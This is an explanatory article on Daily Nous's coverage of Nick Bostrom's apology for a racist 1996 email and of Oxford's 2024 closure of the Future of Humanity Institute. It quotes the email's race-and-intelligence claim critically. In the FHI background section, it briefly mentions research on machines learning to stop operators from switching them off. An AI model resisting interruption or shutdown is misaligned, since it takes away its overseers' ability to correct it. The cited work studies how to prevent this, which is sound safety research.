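# Daily Nous on Nick Bostrom's email apology and the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute, 2023–2024

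## Bostrom, his institute, the email and the blog

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who was a professor at Oxford from 2008 to 2024. He founded and ran a research group there, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). In January 2023 he published an apology for a racist email he had sent to an internet discussion list in the 1990s, when he was a graduate student. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, about four years after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. Daily Nous, a news and discussion blog for professional philosophers, ran one post on the apology and one on the closure.

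### Bostrom and the Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom lists a background in theoretical physics, computational neuroscience, logic and artificial intelligence, as well as philosophy, in his *Curriculum Vitae*. Much of his reputation rests on papers that apply ordinary analytic tools to strange-sounding questions. The public probably knows him best for his 2003 simulation argument. If many civilisations survive long enough to run detailed simulations of people like their ancestors, and choose to do so, simulated people would vastly outnumber the originals, and we should think it likely that we are simulations ourselves. A year earlier he had published a paper on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The second kind includes outcomes that people survive, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny.

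The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, credits FHI with the concept of existential risk, but the paper that introduced it is three years older than the institute. FHI's contribution was staff and conferences. It opened in 2005 with money from James Martin, who saw the present century as make-or-break, and at first it had funding for only three years. Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's closest collaborators, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that in the early period it employed three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. He warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete, which matters more for his claims about influence than for his dates.

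In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute says its purpose was to have philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists study "big-picture questions for human civilization", and that it tried to shield them from ordinary academic pressures. According to Sandberg, the institute's method was to pick an important topic that others had overlooked, show that research on it could make progress, attract people to it, and then leave it to them.

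FHI's work on artificial intelligence is an example of this method. Its members had talked about the danger of AI for years without making it a core part of their research. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI kept growing because the problem of machines far more intelligent than people, especially machines able to improve themselves, went deeper than he had expected. The chapter became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. While he was writing it, FHI held a conference in January 2011 at which it circulated an early manuscript and Demis Hassabis, of the newly founded company DeepMind, gave a talk. FHI also hired two technical researchers on AI safety, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey. In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau published a paper on "safely interruptible agents". A machine that learns from rewards may learn to stop its operators from switching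 it off, since an interruption reduces its reward, and Armstrong and Orseau looked for ways to train machines that would not learn to do this.

FHI also claims a part in the origins of effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, contributed a 2013 paper on the moral case for cost-effectiveness in global health. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. It is linked to existential risk because, if the future could hold far more people than are alive now, even slightly reducing the chance of extinction may do more good than most things anyone could do for the living. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) is FHI's best-known treatment of existential risk for general readers.

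The institute's first major project, funded by the European Union from 2006 to 2008, was on the ethics of human enhancement, and FHI's share concerned cognitive enhancement. FHI moved on around 2010, but Bostrom kept publishing on the subject. He therefore already had a long public record on whether people should use technology to make their children cleverer when his old email on race and intelligence became an issue in 2023.

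### The email

The Extropians list was an unmoderated email forum for people interested in transhumanism, the use of technology to extend human capacities. In August 1996 its members were arguing about whether giving offence can be useful. David Musick (1996), in *Offending People's Minds*, explained that by giving offence he meant presenting one's ideas bluntly, "with no sugar coating", to people who might find them ludicrous or frightening. He did not mean insults or ridicule.

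Bostrom, then 23 and a student at the London School of Economics, replied in support. In *Re: Offending People's Minds*, Bostrom (1996) said he liked "uncompromisingly objective" speech, and that the more repugnant a formulation was, the more it appealed to him, provided it was logically correct. His example was a sentence stating that black people are more stupid than white people. "I like that sentence and think it is true," he wrote. He had begun to notice, though, that talking this way would not get him far, because listeners would conclude that he disliked black people and thought it fair to treat them badly. He denied both. He explained that, from what he had read, he thought it probable that black people had a lower average IQ than mankind in general, and that IQ was closely related to what people ordinarily call smart and stupid. He acknowledged that he might be wrong about the facts.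 He then wrote out what he believed most people would hear instead, a declaration of hatred for black people that included a racial slur.

The email ends with advice on tactics. Bostrom wrote that members of the list might enjoy provocative objectivity, but that it could be a poor way to communicate with people "out there". He told Musick that it was laudable to accustom people to "the offensiveness of truth", so long as Musick was ready for some personal damage.

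The slur appears in Bostrom's account of how a hearer might misunderstand him, but he asserts the claim about intelligence himself, twice, first crudely and then in terms of averages. He gives no cause for the difference he alleges. The email does not mention genes or eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children.

Other members objected at once. Sarah Marr (1996), replying under the same subject line, argued that nobody can speak with pure objectivity while trying to arouse repugnance, and that "stupid" is too emotive for a neutral statement. She worried about damage to the Extropian movement as a whole. Fred Moulton (1996) thought it "at best confusing" to offer the sentence as an example of a truth, and suggested that people looking for offensive truths might start with ones about themselves.

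Bostrom sent the email in 1996. The list archive dates it 24 August, but Marr's and Moulton's replies are dated the 23rd, so at least one timestamp is wrong and the exact day is uncertain. The Daily Nous post, *Why a Philosopher's Racist Email from 26 Years Ago is News Today* (2023), implies 1997 if a reader subtracts 26 from 2023. A contributor to the discussion of *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, on a forum for effective altruists, also wrote "'97". Bostrom's apology also says 26 years, which is correct as a count of completed years because August 1996 was 26 years and some months earlier.

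### The apology

Bostrom begins *Apology for an Old Email*, dated 9 January 2023, by saying he had "caught wind" that somebody was searching a mailing list's archive for embarrassing material to spread. He describes the list as a noisy place where interesting ideas appeared alongside silly, mistaken and offensive ones, and admits he contributed some of each. He thinks it would probably have been best for all of it to stay buried, but because he feared "smear campaigns", he had decided to publish the worst of his own messages first.

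The person searching was Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist who now criticizes longtermism. The Editorial Board's *Nick Bostrom's perfect congruence with bigotry* names Torres as the finder, and Torres gives a fuller account in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. Torres came across the email in 2022 and wrote to everyone in the thread to check that it was genuine, which one of them confirmed. Torres also wrote to Sandberg, who thought it was probably authentic and then "apparently" told Bostrom. Torres inferred that last step, and Bostrom does not name his informant.

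Bostrom next reproduces the email with the slur unmasked, as The Daily Beast's *Nick Bostrom, Oxford Philosopher, Admits Writing Racist N-Word Email* pointed out. Directly below, he writes, "I completely repudiate this disgusting email", then says it "does not accurately represent my views, then or now", and adds that "the invocation of a racial slur was repulsive". He thus disavows the views now, but his denial that he held them then is difficult to reconcile with the email, in which he wrote that he thought the claim true, unless he meant only that the email expressed his views inaccurately. He does not explain which part was inaccurate.

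He adds that he apologised within 24 hours. Surviving messages from the following week neither confirm this nor rule it out. About a day after the email, he suggested that "stupid" might lose its emotive charge if people used the word as though it had none (quoted in a second reply by Marr, 1996). On 26 August, Bostrom (1996) told another member that he would hate to give up "the most expressive part of my language" because public debate had contaminated it. Four days later, he asked whether a critic had mistaken a statement about black people in general for one about every black person (quoted in a reply by Eric Watt Forste, 1996). He may well have apologised within 24 hours, since a person can apologise for a slur and still defend the word "stupid", but if he did, he had not given up the rest of the argument.

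The apology then sets out what Bostrom calls his actual views. He thinks it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrients and basic health care leads to unequal social outcomes, "including sometimes disparities in skills and cognitive capacity". He reports having given many thousands of pounds to charities that work on the problem, among them GiveDirectly, the Black Health Alliance and the Iodine Global Network. In this passage, unlike in the email, Bostrom gives an environmental cause for differences in ability and objects to it on moral grounds. The passage does not mention race, however, or take back the claim about average IQ.

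In the apology, Bostrom asks whether genes contribute to differences between groups in cognitive abilities, and deliberately leaves the question open. He writes that it is not his area of expertise and that he has no particular interest in it. He would leave it to people with more relevant knowledge to debate whether genetic or epigenetic factors play any role "in addition to environmental factors". (Epigenetic factors are changes in how genes operate that don't alter the genes themselves.)

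One can read the refusal as proper modesty, since a philosopher who has not studied a contested empirical question has good reason not to comment on it. But in 1996 Bostrom made a claim about race and IQ based on "what I have read", despite lacking expertise. He could have said that this claim was unfounded without taking any view on genes. The apology never explicitly says this, so readers have to decide whether "completely repudiate" covers the factual claim or only the way he put it. Much of the argument that followed was about this question.

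His answer on eugenics is more definite. He says he does not support it "as the term is commonly understood," and refers to the atrocities of the last century. He adds that academic bioethicists sometimes use the word far more broadly, to include parents having embryos screened during fertility treatment. In that sense he favours some uses and opposes others, and is broadly "favorable to wide parental choice", including for some changes that would count as enhancements rather than therapies. He cites several of his own papers. He withdraws nothing here. He rejects coercive, racist eugenics, which he had not defended in the email, and restates a position he had held in print for years.

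The eugenics passage is easier to understand alongside Torres's series of articles arguing that longtermism descends from eugenics. Torres points to Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, which lists "dysgenic pressures" among them. Bostrom wrote that if less intellectually accomplished people went on having more children, humanity might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species". Torres also cites a 2014 paper on embryo selection in which, by Torres's summary, Bostrom argued that ten rounds of selection could raise IQ by up to 130 points. Torres sees a racial meaning in the 2002 passage. The lines Torres quotes don't name any race, and that reading depends on which groups had higher birth rates at the time. The lines do show that Bostrom's interest in inherited intelligence continued after his student days. This seems at odds with his statement that he isn't interested in the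 genetics of group differences, though the two subjects are distinct.

Bostrom closes by apologising again, "truly and sincerely". He later added to the page an extract from the outcome of Oxford's inquiry, dated 10 August 2023.

### Daily Nous

Justin Weinberg, an associate professor of philosophy at the University of South Carolina, edits Daily Nous. His page, *Justin Weinberg*, lists regret and offensiveness among the topics of his work in ethics. In a notice on the same page as Daily Nous' *How Political Should the APA Be?*, he says he started the blog on 7 March 2014. An early welcome note, on the same page as Daily Nous' *Is "Life" Useless?*, gives the blog's aim as timely news about the philosophy profession. Typical topics included job listings, petitions and disputes within the American Philosophical Association.

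Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of Daily Nous's readers. The closest substitute is a set of worldwide traffic ranks from the measuring service Alexa, which the philosopher Brian Leiter published on his competing blog, Leiter Reports (2020). Daily Nous ranked 529,875th, behind Leiter Reports at 224,454th and a little ahead of a blog called the Philosophers' Cocoon. Leiter said he did not know how accurate the figures were, and Daily Nous had ranked 362,241st only ninety days before, so the ranks show little more than that it was among the more visited philosophy sites. They also predate the Bostrom post by two years.

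In *Comments and Anonymity at Daily Nous*, Daily Nous (2014), Weinberg writes that much of any value the site has for the profession comes from giving its members a forum. Daily Nous' *Comments Policy* asks commenters to imagine themselves at a table with everyone else in the discussion, beside a child who is there to learn how to talk with strangers about controversial subjects. Weinberg moderates the comments, and his stated standard is what makes a good discussion "in my judgment". He strongly prefers real names but accepts pseudonyms if the commenter sticks to one name and gives a working email address, which he does not publish. In Daily Nous' *A Few Reminders about Commenting Here*, he allows exceptions to the rule on names for posts whose topic calls for it.

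Some of the wording must have changed since January 2023, because the current policy covers AI tools that had not been publicly released then. But the scene at the table comes from Weinberg's original policy, which he quotes in *Commenting Here*, a Daily Nous post from the blog's fourth year. He wrote the post after a weekend of bad behaviour in the comments. He explained that he does not watch the site all the time, and that the exchange had been up for a while when he reached it, so he left it there as an example of how online conversations go wrong. A Daily Nous thread therefore reflects who chose to comment and one editor's judgment, and is not a survey of what philosophers think.

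## The January 2023 post on the apology, and Oxford's inquiry

Weinberg published his post on the apology on Friday 13 January 2023, four days after the date on Bostrom's statement. The copy in mjd.id.au's *sociology of philosophy* (2023) is timestamped early Saturday morning, which is consistent with Friday publication if the site uses Australian time.

Other outlets had covered the story before Weinberg did. Sandberg posted a link to the apology on Twitter on Bostrom's behalf on 11 January, as Habiba Banu notes in *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, and The Daily Beast and Vice ran reports the next day. Vice presented Bostrom's influence as the reason to care in its headline, *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email*. It also wrongly called the Extropians list, which was for transhumanists, a "philosophy listserv". Weinberg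 promised readers an explanation beyond the bare facts in his title, "Why a Philosopher's Racist Email from 26 Years Ago is News Today".

### Weinberg's reading of the email

Weinberg introduces Bostrom as an influential Oxford philosopher, calls the email "blatantly racist" and links to the apology, where readers could find the full text. He reads Bostrom as complaining that people would mistake his sentence about black people's intelligence for a racist one because they would hear it as a declaration of hatred. Weinberg concludes, "to put things in an understated way", that the Bostrom of 1997 (the correct year is 1996) "did not have a good understanding of racism". He adds that Bostrom did not understand good communication norms either.

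Weinberg doesn't explain how he gets from the reading to the verdict on racism, but the verdict depends on a broad account of racism, in which it can be racist to believe that a racial group is intellectually inferior, whatever one feels about its members. Bostrom had denied any ill will in the email and seems to have thought that this settled the matter. It does so only if racism consists entirely of ill will and approval of unfair treatment. On the broader account, Bostrom's imagined listeners would have understood him well.

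I think the email itself makes it hard to argue that Bostrom only held a mistaken belief about statistics and put it badly, though a defender could object that these paragraphs leave out its more careful passage about average IQ.

 Someone who only wanted to report an average would have had no reason to like the crude wording, as he said he did.

The remark about communication norms is only half right. Bostrom had noticed the norm, since his email is largely about how badly outsiders react to such talk. But he treated their reactions as something to be managed and gave no sign of thinking that they might have a point. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Some brief, off-the-cuff sociological reflections on the Bostrom email*, shows what he missed by applying the example to effective altruists. Suppose surveys and IQ tests found that effective altruists were more stupid and less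 attractive than other groups. The commenter would report this carefully, if it was important enough to report at all, and would not announce that effective altruists are ugly and stupid and add "I like this sentence". Nor would the commenter trust someone who talked that way to look after their interests or to lead an institute concerned with humanity's future. This argument holds whether or not the claim about IQ is true. The commenter expressly declined to apply it to Bostrom as he was in 2023.

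Weinberg then asks, "What about the Nick Bostrom of today?" and begins to quote the apology. The copy at mjd.id.au ends at the first quoted line, so it doesn't include Weinberg's answer to the question in his title or any readers' comments.

### Whether the email was news

Weinberg deals quickly with the email Bostrom wrote as a student and then turns to the apology he wrote as a professor, which suggests that Weinberg considered the apology the news. That would be the best choice. The email was 26 years old, but the apology was four days old and set out Bostrom's current views on group differences and eugenics. A public statement on those subjects by a prominent Oxford philosopher was news for a blog about the philosophy profession.

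The main objection to the coverage is that nobody should have to answer in middle age for what they wrote as a student. *I Support Bostrom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, saw no value in judging him by an email he sent decades earlier. A commenter on *[Linkpost] Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* argued that almost everyone of Bostrom's age has probably done something at least as horrible. Someone replied that plenty of people get through their youth without making egregiously racist statements, and that high standards are fine. The reply seems right about how common such behaviour is, though it doesn't show how long a person should be blamed for it. The same person said the real problem was the apology. Bostrom wrote that in January 2023, so the objection has little force against a report on it.

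The objection is harder to answer because Bostrom published the email out of fear that someone else would. If an apology made under that pressure makes old words news, anyone willing to dig through archives can create news about anyone. So the apology's date alone doesn't justify treating the email as news. The old words must also bear on some present matter.

There were several reasons to cover Bostrom's email. He directed a research institute and belonged to a faculty that taught black students, and Oxford had begun to investigate. Torres gave another reason in Truthdig, arguing that the email exposes racist foundations in longtermism. This is the weakest reason to cover the email in particular, because the email is about giving offence and contains no argument about future generations. Torres's case has to rest on Bostrom's published papers, which were already available.

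Daily Nous has covered much older racism on similar grounds. Its tag page for racism lists several posts about David Hume, who in 1753 added a racist footnote to his essay on national characters. One is about whether to go on honouring Hume with buildings and statues, and another is about how to teach him. Both connect an old text to a decision that people have to make now. The comparison is imperfect because Hume can't apologise or lose his job, but it shows that a text's age didn't rule out coverage on the blog.

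### Reactions among effective altruists

Effective altruists had more at stake than most philosophers because Bostrom's institute had helped shape their movement. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, condemned his "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words", according to the Lifeboat Foundation's repost of a Guardian report, *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*. The phrase could refer to the email, the apology or both.

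The same report mentions academics who found Bostrom evasive on eugenics because he said he did not support it "as the term is commonly understood". This is a little unfair, since he went on to state his position. The charge of evasiveness better fits his silence about the email's factual claim.

Banu, who criticized the apology, wrote that she found the discussion incredibly stressful and debate about race and IQ exceptionally hard emotionally. She hardly ever posted on the forum, and she said in advance that she would not take part in extensive debate in the comments. If people insulted by a claim are more likely to avoid arguing about it, the comments will give a skewed picture of opinion in the community.

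*I Support Bostrom* says that its author, who is black and Nigerian, thought slightly better of Bostrom after the affair because he had been honest and had not professed more acceptable views than the ones he held. This praise assumes that Bostrom holds an unpopular opinion on genes and group differences, as many of his critics also assumed, but in the apology he declined to take a view on the question. *I Support Bostrom* also claims that the young Bostrom did not endorse the email on reflection, which is as hard to reconcile with the email's text as Bostrom's own denial.

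One commenter on the post made a more practical criticism. If Bostrom believed this was the best apology he could honestly write, the commenter thought less of him as a "grand strategist for humanity", given the backlash and the possible damage to his work and to effective altruism. This is a good criticism because the commenter accepted that the apology had to be honest and still found it inadequate. Another forum contributor called for him to resign as director of FHI.

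### Oxford's response in January

A university spokesperson told the student newspaper Cherwell (*Philosophy don apologises for racist email*) that Oxford and its Faculty of Philosophy were looking into the matter, and that the university condemned "in the strongest terms possible" the views Bostrom had expressed "in his communications". The spokesperson also said that neither the content nor the language fitted Oxford's commitment to diversity and equality.

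The Faculty Board put its own statement on the faculty's website on 13 January, the day of Weinberg's post. The Board began with academic freedom, saying that the faculty "does not moderate opinions expressed by its members". It added that the faculty expected certain standards of behaviour and had no room for hate speech. Without naming Bostrom, the Board then rejected "both the views themselves and the abhorrent language" in which he had originally expressed them.

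These positions don't contradict each other, since a faculty can disagree with a member's opinion and still leave the member free to hold it. But the Board surprisingly described the views it was rejecting as having come to light in the "historic email and their recent apology". Taken literally, this means the Board also rejected something in the apology, though it did not say what. The most likely candidates are Bostrom's refusal to rule out a genetic explanation of group differences and his support for some forms of enhancement. He had defended such enhancement in academic journals for years while employed at Oxford. Perhaps the Board only meant that the apology had brought the email to light, and worded it loosely.

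The chair of the Board sent the statement to all philosophy students, with details of university and college welfare services. The chair also promised that the faculty would develop its work against racism. The faculty apparently planned to invite students to a meeting later in the term.

Joyce Ekakoro, a third-year student of philosophy, politics and economics, told Cherwell that it was hard enough to arrive at Oxford as part of a minority, and that it stung to find that staff who should be supporting students viewed them "so deplorably". She hoped the university would act. Deborah Ogunnoiki, a third-year classics student who also studied philosophy, told the paper she was frightened that someone who could have taught her or her teachers would casually suggest that her race made her less intelligent. She felt that the department was protecting Bostrom more than its black students.

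A tutor who expects less of black students can harm them by giving a lower mark or a weaker reference, even while wishing them well, so Ogunnoiki's worry does not depend on whether Bostrom hates anyone. Nobody Cherwell quoted accused Bostrom of having done this. But the worry explains why a denial of ill will, such as the one in the original email, would not reassure the students, and why they cared whether he had given up the belief itself.

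### The outcome in August

The inquiry ended on 10 August 2023, about seven months after the apology. The only public account of its outcome is a passage that Bostrom added to the page carrying his apology. In it, the writers tell him that "we do not consider you to be a racist" or to hold racist views. They judge the January apology sincere and, after an ellipsis, say the same of his acknowledgement of the distress his actions caused and his appreciation for the time people had given to the process. They were also encouraged that he had "already embarked on a journey of deep and meaningful reflection".

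These are strong findings in his favour, from people who had months to investigate, and they count against the view that the apology was cynical. They help less with the question that had divided its readers, because a sincere apology can still leave out something important. The passage does not mention the claim about average IQ, so it is unclear whether the investigators asked Bostrom if he still believed it, or whether they thought believing it would be racist.

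The findings are also hard to reconcile with the January statements. The Faculty Board had said that it did not moderate its members' opinions, which suggests that an inquiry would examine conduct, but the published passage is mostly about Bostrom's character and beliefs. If the Board meant to reject views in the apology, the investigators either disagreed with it or did not regard those views as racist. The investigators may also have been different people from the Board. Bostrom attributes the outcome to Oxford University and does not say who the "we" is.

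Bostrom chose the extract and had an obvious interest in choosing the kindest lines. That is a reason for caution about the ellipsis, which could stand for a sentence of pleasantries or several pages of criticism, but not a reason to doubt the quoted wording, which Oxford could easily have corrected. The extract does not show whether the investigators found that he had broken any rule, whether they imposed or recommended anything, or what evidence they considered. The "learning and self-education" it mentions could be reading he did on his own or something the university asked him to do. He remained director until FHI closed the following April, so the inquiry did not lead to his removal as director, whatever part the email may have played in the closure.

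Daily Nous does not seem to have reported the outcome of the inquiry. Its listing for the tag "racism" includes the January post and several later ones, but none about the outcome, though such a post could have a different tag. Weinberg often adds "(updated)" to a title when he revises a post. The January post's title does not include it, but he could have changed the text without changing the title.

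The same listing shows fuller coverage of Nathan Cofnas, a Cambridge philosopher whose research on race led the Leverhulme Trust, the charity funding his fellowship, to investigate him. Daily Nous reported the start of that investigation and, later, that Emmanuel College had cut ties with him. Oxford's decision became public through a few lines at the end of a seven-month-old statement on Bostrom's website, where an editor could easily have missed it, so the difference in coverage need not reflect bias against him.

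## The April 2024 post on the institute's closure

FHI closed eight months after Oxford's inquiry ended in Bostrom's favour. Daily Nous reported the closure two days later, on 18 April 2024, in *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute*.

Daily Nous reported that the closure "appears to be the result of decisions by Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy", and that Bostrom would be leaving the university. It relied on the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, which describes "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty, and on Sandberg's final report, from which it quoted two paragraphs. In them, Sandberg describes "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He says that the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020, that lead researchers and promising junior ones then left, and that in late 2023 the faculty announced it would not renew the remaining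 staff's contracts.

Both documents come from the institute, which had an obvious interest in blaming the faculty. Their sequence of events is probably accurate, since Oxford has had ample time to dispute it and doesn't seem to have done so. But Daily Nous said the faculty's reasons for the freeze were not public and might have to do with personnel, administration, funding priorities, dislike of FHI's research or "something else altogether". It asked commenters not to speculate.

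The post's request that readers not discuss the theories it lists is a little odd, but it makes sense on a blog for a small profession, where many readers could have identified people in "the Faculty" and a false accusation would have been hard to take back. The request still let anyone with actual knowledge comment. A stored copy of the post ends partway through the summary of FHI's research, before the later update and the readers' comments, and doesn't mention the email up to that point.

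It was defensible for Daily Nous to leave the email out, since nobody had shown that it played a part in the closure. The student newspaper Cherwell reminded readers of the racist email in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, which took its headline from Torres's description of FHI's work. Cherwell never claimed that the email caused the closure, but its readers could hardly have avoided wondering whether it did. Unless Daily Nous mentioned the email later in its post, readers who had missed the January 2023 post would not have known that the faculty had publicly rejected views of Bostrom's the year before. A sentence of background, with a warning that no one had established a connection, would have served them better.

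Daily Nous later added a statement from the university, which gave Cherwell a nearly identical one. Oxford said that it had "taken the difficult decision" to close FHI and that the institute had made an important contribution to the study of humanity's future, and it thanked the research team. In the Daily Nous version, the university also said that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue to work in the field. Oxford did not give its reasons for closing the institute or say what made the decision difficult.

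When Ough later sent the university detailed questions, he received a slightly different statement, in which Oxford said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided on closure "after such consideration". This is at least a hint that the trouble was organisational, though one could say the same of almost any closure. Both statements leave it unclear who decided. FHI blames the faculty, while Oxford's statement to Cherwell presents the closure as the university's decision. Perhaps the faculty ended the contracts and the university then closed an institute with no staff.

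### The freeze

In 2018 Open Philanthropy, a funder inspired by effective altruism, gave FHI £13.3 million. According to Sandberg, this was the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. FHI grew to about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic. Ough writes that it had become larger than the body that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. But FHI never spent a large part of the grant. Sandberg attributes this first to the faculty's limited capacity to administer hiring, and then to the freeze.

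Ough dates the freeze to late 2020 and says that it shocked the institute, but it can't have been a complete surprise. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, the chapter on FHI in his 2025 book *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, he reports that staff held a brainstorming session in 2019 about threats to FHI's existence. They put their ideas in a shared document, which apparently went unread afterwards, and voted on them. Many suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", and at least one person specifically mentioned a hiring freeze. Someone else worried that too much of FHI's research would end up in private documents that nobody read.

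FHI could occasionally negotiate an exception to the freeze, but by June 2022 its staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level. Its largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 and became an independent organisation. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's restrictions. He also says that FHI lost the ability to update its own website in 2022.

FHI's reliance on short contracts made it especially vulnerable once it could no longer recruit. Sandberg explains that firing anyone at Oxford is "basically impossible", so the institute offered contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30% of them. This let it take chances on unusual people and keep the ones who suited it, but when recruitment stopped, it could not replace those who left. The faculty could then close the institute without dismissing anyone, by waiting for the last contracts to run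 out.

### Bureaucracy

Sandberg's best-known example of the suffocation is "the Oxford", a joke unit of effort that one of FHI's administrators invented. One Oxford is the work of reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

Some of the delays had more serious consequences. Jan Kulveit, who had led a COVID-19 forecasting project at FHI during the first wave, wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world. He told Ough that a philanthropic funder had offered the money, but that the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers. The expansion never happened. Sandberg says it was also nearly impossible to hire senior staff from disciplines other than philosophy, which is a serious handicap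 for an interdisciplinary institute.

Bostrom has called the closure "death by bureaucracy". He told Ough that the faculty was used to replacing one teacher of ancient philosophy with another every forty years, whereas FHI wanted to hire quickly and change direction. The mismatch seems real, and people on both sides of the argument about Bostrom accept it, though his description is a caricature.

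Bureaucracy doesn't fully explain the freeze, though. Slow paperwork can frustrate an institute for decades without closing it, but somebody had to decide on a freeze and then keep it in force for more than three years. The 308 emails show that the faculty was slow, not why it imposed the freeze.

They do suggest one possible reason. Someone in the faculty or the university presumably had to handle that correspondence, and there would have been more of it as FHI grew. According to Bostrom, Oxford said it closed FHI because it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage it. Sandberg's remark about the faculty's limited capacity for hiring supports this, and it is more convincing because he is a critic of the faculty.

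The bandwidth explanation has two difficulties. FHI had millions of pounds unspent, so it could presumably have paid for more administrators, unless Oxford's rules prevented it. FHI had also discussed moving to the Faculty of Physics, which would have relieved the philosophers of the work. FHI staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the transfer. If they were right, the faculty wanted more than a lighter workload, but Ough reports no evidence for the suspicion.

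### Bostrom's management

Sandberg puts part of the blame on FHI itself. Under the heading "Where we failed", his report says that FHI did not invest enough in university politics to form a stable long-term relationship with the faculty. He says it also made "serious missteps" several times because it misjudged how other parts of the university would take a message. He adds that an organisation needs to replace informal habits with more structure as it grows, and that FHI "somewhat failed" to do this.

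Sandberg makes the same point more gently in his personal essay, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024). He compares Oxford to a coral reef of old institutions built on top of one another, full of holes where colourful fish can thrive. In his comparison, FHI was a fish that outgrew its hole and had to either stay exposed to predators or enlarge the hole and upset the neighbours. This implies that growth caused the trouble, which fits the dates well, since the large grant came in 2018 and the freeze in 2020.

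Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped to run FHI in its earlier years, was blunter. He wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that in his time it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Ough's examples include the university reproving staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments, and the faculty paying monthly charges for a SIM card that FHI had bought for a guest and forgotten to cancel. One such episode is unlikely to close a research institute, but a faculty that has dealt with many may be less willing to grant an exception when something important comes up.

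The most detailed criticism came from Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers and resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, which he later showed to Ough, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff, and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom thought it well meant but "a bit of a facepalm", and said it had set FHI back about a year in its dealings with the administration.

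The letter can't have helped cause the freeze, because it came afterwards, whatever damage it did later. The conduct it describes was older. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, makes a related criticism in *The Misfit Prodigy*, that stubbornness may be a good quality in a philosopher but a bad one in the head of an institute that has to survive in a "deeply political" setting. This seems fair, and it explains why people who admired Bostrom's independence often despaired of his management.

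Bad management does not fully explain the timing, however. Ó hÉigeartaigh was describing the first half of the 2010s, and FHI kept growing for years after that. If Bostrom had always been difficult, something else must have changed by 2020, most likely the institute's size. Several former staff also told Ough that relations became worse when a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. The chair declined to comment, so only the staff's account is available. FHI staff also recalled that Open Philanthropy, at FHI's request, had asked the vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, and that Oxford did not like it. A faculty might understandably resent an institute's largest donor going over its head.

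### FHI's research

Daily Nous had also listed dissatisfaction with FHI's research among the possible reasons for the closure. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, and that FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". An academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers had a low opinion of FHI. That impression is second-hand, and a whole faculty is unlikely to have had one opinion.

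In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *FHI has shut down yesterday*, one commenter sympathised with Oxford because they felt the line between inquiry and activism had blurred at FHI. Their example was a paper proposing a new British institute for biological security, which they said did not belong in a university even if its conclusions were right. Another person replied that social scientists routinely publish policy recommendations, many of them far more controversial. The reply is persuasive about that paper, though its writer allowed that some academics might be more sceptical of other topics FHI worked on.

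If the faculty objected to big questions about the future as such, it was inconsistent, because it also housed the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre with close ties to effective altruism. Ough calls that institute less zany than FHI and "more academically legible", and cites its survival as a sign that such an institute could work within the faculty's bureaucracy. His comparison is now out of date. The Global Priorities Institute outlived FHI by more than a year, but it closed at the end of July 2025, shortly after his book went to press.

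According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy within four months of closing FHI, promising "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. Ough assumes that Oxford meant the lab to replace FHI, with new staff and more deference to classical philosophy. He may be right, but a description similar to FHI's doesn't prove it. The announcement does make it unlikely that the faculty had simply lost interest in the subject. It also raises the awkward question of how a faculty without the bandwidth for FHI had enough for the lab. The answer may just be that a new lab is small.

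### The email

The email cannot explain the start of the freeze, which came more than two years before the email became public in January 2023. In 2019, staff had predicted something like the freeze. A commenter on *FHI has shut down yesterday*, who had been a consultant to a review of FHI's position in Oxford before the controversy, wrote that relations with the faculty and the university were "already highly dysfunctional". The commenter also couldn't imagine that the controversy had helped FHI win allies.

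Torres's understanding is that the email was the "last straw". This is compatible with the previous paragraph, since a last straw implies earlier problems. The email could have influenced the later decisions, since the faculty decided against renewing the contracts in late 2023, within months of the end of the inquiry. But Torres had found the email, and so had some stake in its importance. A gap of a few months is also weak evidence of a cause, especially when the institute had been shrinking for three years.

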